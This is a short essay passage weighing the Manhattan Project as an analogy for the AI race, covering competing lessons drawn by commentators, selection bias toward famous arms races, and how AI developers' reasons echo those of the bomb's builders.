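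No one can rerun the history without Hiroshima or Stalin to find out which causes mattered, so people can draw the lesson they prefer. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) finds that the Manhattan Project's real lessons were talent and steady research funding. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises the project's physicists for checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* concludes that scientists have the influence, and therefore the duty, to resist. All three lessons may be sound, but the history cannot show which matters most for AI.

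Researchers also chose this case because it is famous, and it is famous partly because restraint came late. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely in battle, and few people remember it. Anyone who studies only the famous races will probably underestimate how often countries avoid one. (Blinding lasers were also much easier to give up than AI would be, so the bias may not be large for technologies this valuable.)

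The people building AI also know the nuclear story. According to Minval Politika, Dario Amodei recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched the same book for the reasons the bomb's builders gave and found them eerily similar to those AI developers give today. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will very probably build it.

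The similarity between the two groups' reasons is evidence, but it would be stronger if they had reached those reasons independently. Some AI developers may have learned from Rhodes to see themselves as the scientists who must get there first. Others may have learned to check whether a rival is really racing, as Belfield advises. If enough developers do this, AI will take a different course from the bomb, and it will be hard to tell whether that happened because the comparison was wrong or because people acted on it.
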